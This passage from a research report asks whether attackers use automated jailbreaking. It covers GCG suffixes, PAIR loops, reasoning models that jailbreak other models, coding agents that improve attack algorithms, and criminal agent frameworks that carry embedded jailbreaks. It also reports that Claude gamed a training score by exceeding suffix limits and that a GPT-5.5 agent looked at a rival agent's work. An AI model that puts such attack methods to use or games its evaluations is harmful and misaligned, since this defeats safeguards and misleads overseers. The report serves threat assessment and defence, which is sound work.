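Investigators don't notice every use, however. Vets have to allow for this when they want to show that a herd is free of an infection, because their tests miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of ways to show that livestock are free of a disease, call this "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". If investigators would notice only a fraction *d* of uses, the chance of noticing the method in any one case is *p* × *d*, and the limit becomes

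$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times d}$$

Suppose investigators have examined 60 independent cases without a sighting. This number is illustrative, because nobody has counted the independent cases in the threat reports or measured *d*.

| Share of uses that investigators would notice (*d*) | Upper limit on the true share of attackers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 12%, as with the monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* | 42% |
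| 5% | 100% |

If investigators would notice every use, probably at most 5% of attackers use the method. If they would notice one use in five, up to 25% of attackers could be using it. If they would notice only one in 20, the 60 cases rule out almost nothing. These percentages are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true share could be zero in every row.

The cases are also unlikely to be independent. Attackers copy each other's prompts, and several companies may report on the same group. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a standard correction for data that come in clusters, called the design effect:

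$$D = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

*b* is the number of cases in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. If the 60 cases came in clusters of five with a *ρ* of 0.25, *D* would be 2. The 60 cases would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limits of 5% and 25% would rise to about 10% and 50%.

Even with more cases of the same kind, the calculation would still assume that every attacker is equally likely to end up in the sample. Meletis and colleagues warn that this kind of assumption usually fails. If careful attackers never appear in the record, the limit applies only to careless ones.

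### Missing suffixes tell more than missing loops

The best reply to these doubts is that *d* should be high for gibberish suffixes, because anyone reading a log would notice them and a provider can search for them automatically. Their absence from the Talos logs is therefore informative.

For loops, *d* could be very low. If investigators would notice 80% of gibberish suffixes but only 10% of loops, the same 60 cases would mean that at most about 6% of attackers use suffixes and at most 50% use loops. Both detection rates are guesses, but loops are probably harder to notice than suffixes.

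This argument doesn't cover all optimized text. A suffix that reads smoothly could pass for an odd sentence, and the web scans could have missed even gibberish because they searched for familiar phrases. Loops are easier to detect in recovered files than in prompts, because the files may include the program that runs the loop. The lack of loops in the files Talos examined would be more informative if Talos had said how many complete sets of files it examined.

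### Data that would narrow the doubt

The most useful evidence would be counts of jailbreak methods from the providers. Anthropic has published similar counts for hacking techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified 13,873 observations using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and found that 560 of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware.

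Anthropic could classify the same 832 accounts by how their users dealt with refusals, separating pretexts, rewording, optimized suffixes and attacker-model loops. If it found no optimized suffixes, the upper limit on the share of accounts using them would be about 0.4% with perfect detection, or 2% if investigators would notice one use in five. But Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and some may belong to the same people, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

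Providers could also measure *d* directly. Their own testers could run GCG and PAIR against a live service without warning the monitoring team, then count how many of the attacks the team detected. The result would show, for each method, whether a lack of sightings is good evidence that attackers aren't using it.

Other observers could make their evidence more informative with little extra work. Security firms could publish how many logs they examined and say whether they searched the files for known jailbreak tools. Forum monitors could report how many posts they checked. Web researchers such as Khodayari and colleagues could measure perplexity on a random sample of a million pages, which would take less than a thousandth of the computing power of a full scan.

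## Do AI agents make automated jailbreaking easy enough to spread?

AI agents have removed much of the work of running an automated jailbreak. In research, language models have jailbroken other models with little human help, and coding agents have improved on GCG. Outside research, attackers have used agents to carry out whole break-ins, but the jailbreaks in known cases still rely on fixed, readable text. Agents are most likely to spread the use of attacker-model loops, in which one model repeatedly tries to jailbreak another and which cost little to run once someone has set them up.

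### Was skill the obstacle?

To run PAIR in 2023, an attacker had to download research code, fix whatever was broken, connect it to an attacker model, a target and a judge, and check which successes were real. Writing a prompt by hand required none of this. One explanation for the low uptake is that the tools were too much trouble and attackers would have used easier ones. A coding agent such as Claude Code can now install a program, fix its errors, run it and read the results, and a language model can write the attempts and judge the replies.

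There is good evidence that agents can do this work. Fang and colleagues had agents turn published attacks into working code. In the Talos logs, a user with little programming knowledge got a model to build a denial-of-service tool. Someone who can do that could probably get an agent to install PAIR.

Lack of skill may not have been what held attackers back. Public reports don't show skilled groups using these loops either, although some of those groups run HexStrike or have agents that rebuild malware until it escapes detection. Agents therefore matter most for attackers who lack technical skill and can't get past refusals with a simple cover story.

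### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, can jailbreak other models on their own. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and a set of instructions, then let each one talk to nine target models for ten turns. They repeated this for 70 requests, on subjects from cybercrime to explosives. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and only a reply detailed enough for a layperson to follow was supposed to get a 5.

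The overall success rate was 97.14%, but this only means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score at least once. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each request had 360 chances. An attacker who needs an answer from one particular model has much worse odds:

| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
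| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Success also depended on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak.

No person stepped in once a conversation had begun. The human effort went into the instructions, which Hagendorff and colleagues refined through extensive testing. The attacker didn't seem able to succeed when they gave it only a brief order to jailbreak the target. They haven't published the full instructions, so a beginner would have to write working instructions of their own. But if someone posted an equally good set on a forum, other people could copy it as easily as a DAN prompt.

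Hagendorff and colleagues argue that safety could get worse as models improve, because better reasoning helps models break other models' safeguards. As evidence, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and got only four top scores in 900 replies. But Qwen3, a reasoning model, also did badly. The experiment didn't follow successive generations of attackers and targets, so it can't show which side is improving faster.

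The researchers couldn't verify every answer and didn't run all the code, so some of the successes might be useless to a criminal.

An attacker may not need a large model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes "investigator" models that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Some with only a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. Training one takes expertise, but a finished model could spread through downloads. But AmpleGCG's trained models were free to download, and its GitHub page attracted little interest.

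### Coding agents that improve the search

Agents can also rewrite the attack program itself. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 attack methods, including GCG and many methods derived from it. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new method, tested it on a graphics processor and used the result to plan the next one. It repeated this cycle about 100 times per run.

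| Target | Best earlier method | Best method from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

The first row covers 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the request as safe, so an attacker would still have to get past the model that the classifier protects. In the second test, the attack only had to make the model output the word "Hacked". The agent had developed that method on three smaller models from other families. The method also worked on the new model, but it still needed that model's gradients to make each suffix.

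The agent depended heavily on earlier human work. Most of its progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and it did much worse when it started with only GCG. The researchers also had to watch for cheating. In one run, Claude began making the suffix longer than allowed and trying random starting points, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests. An agent running on GPT-5.5 looked at a rival agent's work on the same computers and tried to build on it.

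The computing is now cheap. Each attack on the safety classifier had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre GPU that manages 100 trillion operations a second would finish in 50 minutes, which costs about $2.50 at $3 an hour. However, the method works only on models whose parameters the attacker has, and such an attacker could use Heretic instead. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited for a similar reason, and its attacks have been published.

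A method that needs only the target's replies would be more useful against closed models. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks. A fixed test runs the program against target models, three judges score the replies, and the agent's change stays only if the score is good enough. AutoRISE searches for a better way to produce jailbreaks, whereas PAIR searches for one prompt at a time.

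Improvements in white-box attacks, which are developed with access to a model's weights, could also transfer to closed models. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview, Matt Fredrikson discusses jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and worked directly on the most advanced models available. He also describes training AI attackers with reinforcement learning. Fredrikson heads Gray Swan, whose contests have drawn more than 15,000 people to attack AI systems for prize money.

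Fredrikson also co-wrote the original GCG paper, so he may have been describing its 2023 results. CyberScoop's summary of the interview doesn't include the models' names or success rates. The interview therefore can't outweigh the recent tests in which suffixes made on a small open model rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

The best-known claim of an agent-driven jailbreak outside a laboratory comes from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker whose work also appears in the collection by Zhu and colleagues. In June 2026, Pliny claimed on X to have used sophisticated multi-agent prompting to get useful information from Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted several screenshots and an alleged copy of the model's system prompt.

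Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an AI-written summary of the dispute, the company said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The first point is plausible because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions on some sensitive topics, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. A screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation can therefore contain another model's answer.

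Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Most people would say Fable 5 had been jailbroken if it gave general information it was meant to withhold, but Anthropic reserves the word for attacks that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic has acknowledged that developers have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed one. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Pliny's reputation depends on breaking new models and Anthropic's on protecting them.

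Pliny made the claim and published material to support it, but the public evidence doesn't establish that Pliny got past the classifiers, or how much of the work the agents did. "Multi-agent" could mean a loop in which models revise failed prompts, or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. In either case, Pliny was demonstrating an attack rather than using it operationally.

### Agents that automate the break-in

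Criminals have used agents for the rest of an attack. Hephaestus, the framework that Cisco Talos found, can carry out a break-in without human action, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. Its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into multiple systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. ThreatCluster, a site that tracks security research, lists an August 2026 report on Hephaestus attacks against government and educational institutions in Indonesia.

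Hephaestus divides the work among more than a dozen agents, including a scout and specialists in cloud systems, and has 15 playbooks for separate stages. No agent has the full objective, so the agents' requests rarely look like parts of an attack. Neutral wording makes the requests look even more ordinary. Talos found little or no evidence that the models objected.

In this design, software automatically sends prompts that get models to do things they are meant to refuse. However, Talos gives no indication that Hephaestus searches for jailbreaks by rewording refused requests. The operators had little reason to build such a search because the models rarely refused.

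Talos expects more private toolkits like Hephaestus, partly because AI agents can improve them by analysing their logs. These toolkits could later start searching for jailbreaks if an agent used the logs to find refusals and reword the prompts that caused them.

The security company Symantec found another highly automated attack in the summer of 2026, when an attacker's agent tried to use the company's honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the instructions the agent sent. The agent was meant to run on other people's AI models, scan for targets, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

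The instructions included a ready-made jailbreak. One part presented collecting passwords and keys as ordinary software development, and another gave the model the role of a devoted companion. Both are familiar kinds of hand-written prompt. The operators sent this text before the decoy had answered, so they hadn't adapted it to this target. They could have refined it earlier with a program, but Markovic reports no sign of that.

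The case still shows that criminals can get the resources for a search. At one query per step, 100,000 steps would be enough for about 1,100 full PAIR attacks. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for the computing, and the attacker would have no account of their own to lose.

### Why easier tools may not be enough

An agent may refuse to help with jailbreaking. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation when it recognised that it had jailbroken the target. An attacker could use an uncensored model instead, but it would also have to be capable. Hagendorff and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for their comparison because it was unlikely to refuse, but it was poor at jailbreaking.

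But refusals are not a dependable barrier. Claude wrote new attack algorithms for the *Claudini* researchers, and a criminal could pretend to be a researcher. Fredrikson's interview also covers a benchmark on which models refused harmful requests in text but complied once they had tools. Kimi K2.6, one of the models Trim recommended to forum readers when Claude refused, did about as well as Opus 4.6 at improving the algorithms.

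Better defences may also make attacks take more tries. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if the conversation had turned towards harm. Only five of 900 prompts then led to a top score when DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker. They didn't test how often this would block harmless conversations. Anthropic says it designed Fable 5's safeguards so that a jailbreak would either work for few requests or be very expensive to find. It also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

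However, the need for more tries could make automation more attractive. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used a toolkit called HackAgent to test 7,826 harmful requests with hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than most people could make by hand.

The number of tries at which a loop becomes cheaper than typing is

$$n = \frac{S_{\text{loop}} - S_{\text{hand}}}{c_{\text{hand}} - c_{\text{loop}}}$$

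where *S* is the cost of setting up each method and *c* is the cost of each try. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that the attacker's time is worth $30 an hour, a first hand-written prompt costs $5, each further try by hand costs $1 and each try by the loop costs 10 cents. If installing the loop takes two hours, it costs $60 and becomes cheaper after about 61 tries. If an agent reduces the attacker's work to 20 minutes, the setup costs $10 and the loop becomes cheaper from the sixth try.

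These figures are illustrative and assume that both methods are equally likely to work on each try. They suggest that agents could make automation worthwhile for requests that models refuse repeatedly. But many of the attackers in the Talos logs needed only one false claim of permission, so typing a prompt by hand is still less work for them.

### Signs of a shift

The clearest evidence of automated jailbreaking by attackers would be recovered files that show a model refusing a request, an agent writing several new versions of it, and the attacker using the successful one in a real operation. In a framework like Hephaestus, investigators could look for an agent assigned to handle refusals. Unit 42 found a "godmode" skill, and a log of it running after a refusal would also be strong evidence.

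A provider might see an account send dozens of rewordings within minutes of a refusal, and then see other accounts use the version that worked. The rewordings alone could come from a company testing its own product. The activity would be harder to explain innocently if the successful prompt were then used to produce malware or phishing pages.

If forum sellers began replacing broken jailbreaks for many models at once, within hours of every update and week after week, that would suggest automation, because so many replacements would be difficult to produce by hand. Speed alone would prove little, since one ReHub member claimed to have written prompts for Fable 5 within a day of its release.

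Bug bounties could give an earlier warning. Anthropic now has a bug bounty on HackerOne for jailbreaks that might let people use Fable 5 for hacking. None of the 15 bounty jailbreaks collected by Zhu and colleagues came from an optimization program. If agents found a large share of new bounty jailbreaks, automation would have become a practical way to get results, and criminals would have the same reason to adopt it.

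Agents may also expose the people who use them. Unit 42 learned how one autonomous attack agent worked because the agent started a file server in its own home directory, which revealed its tools and some of its targets. If inexperienced attackers start running jailbreak loops through agents, researchers should find some of their logs in the same way.
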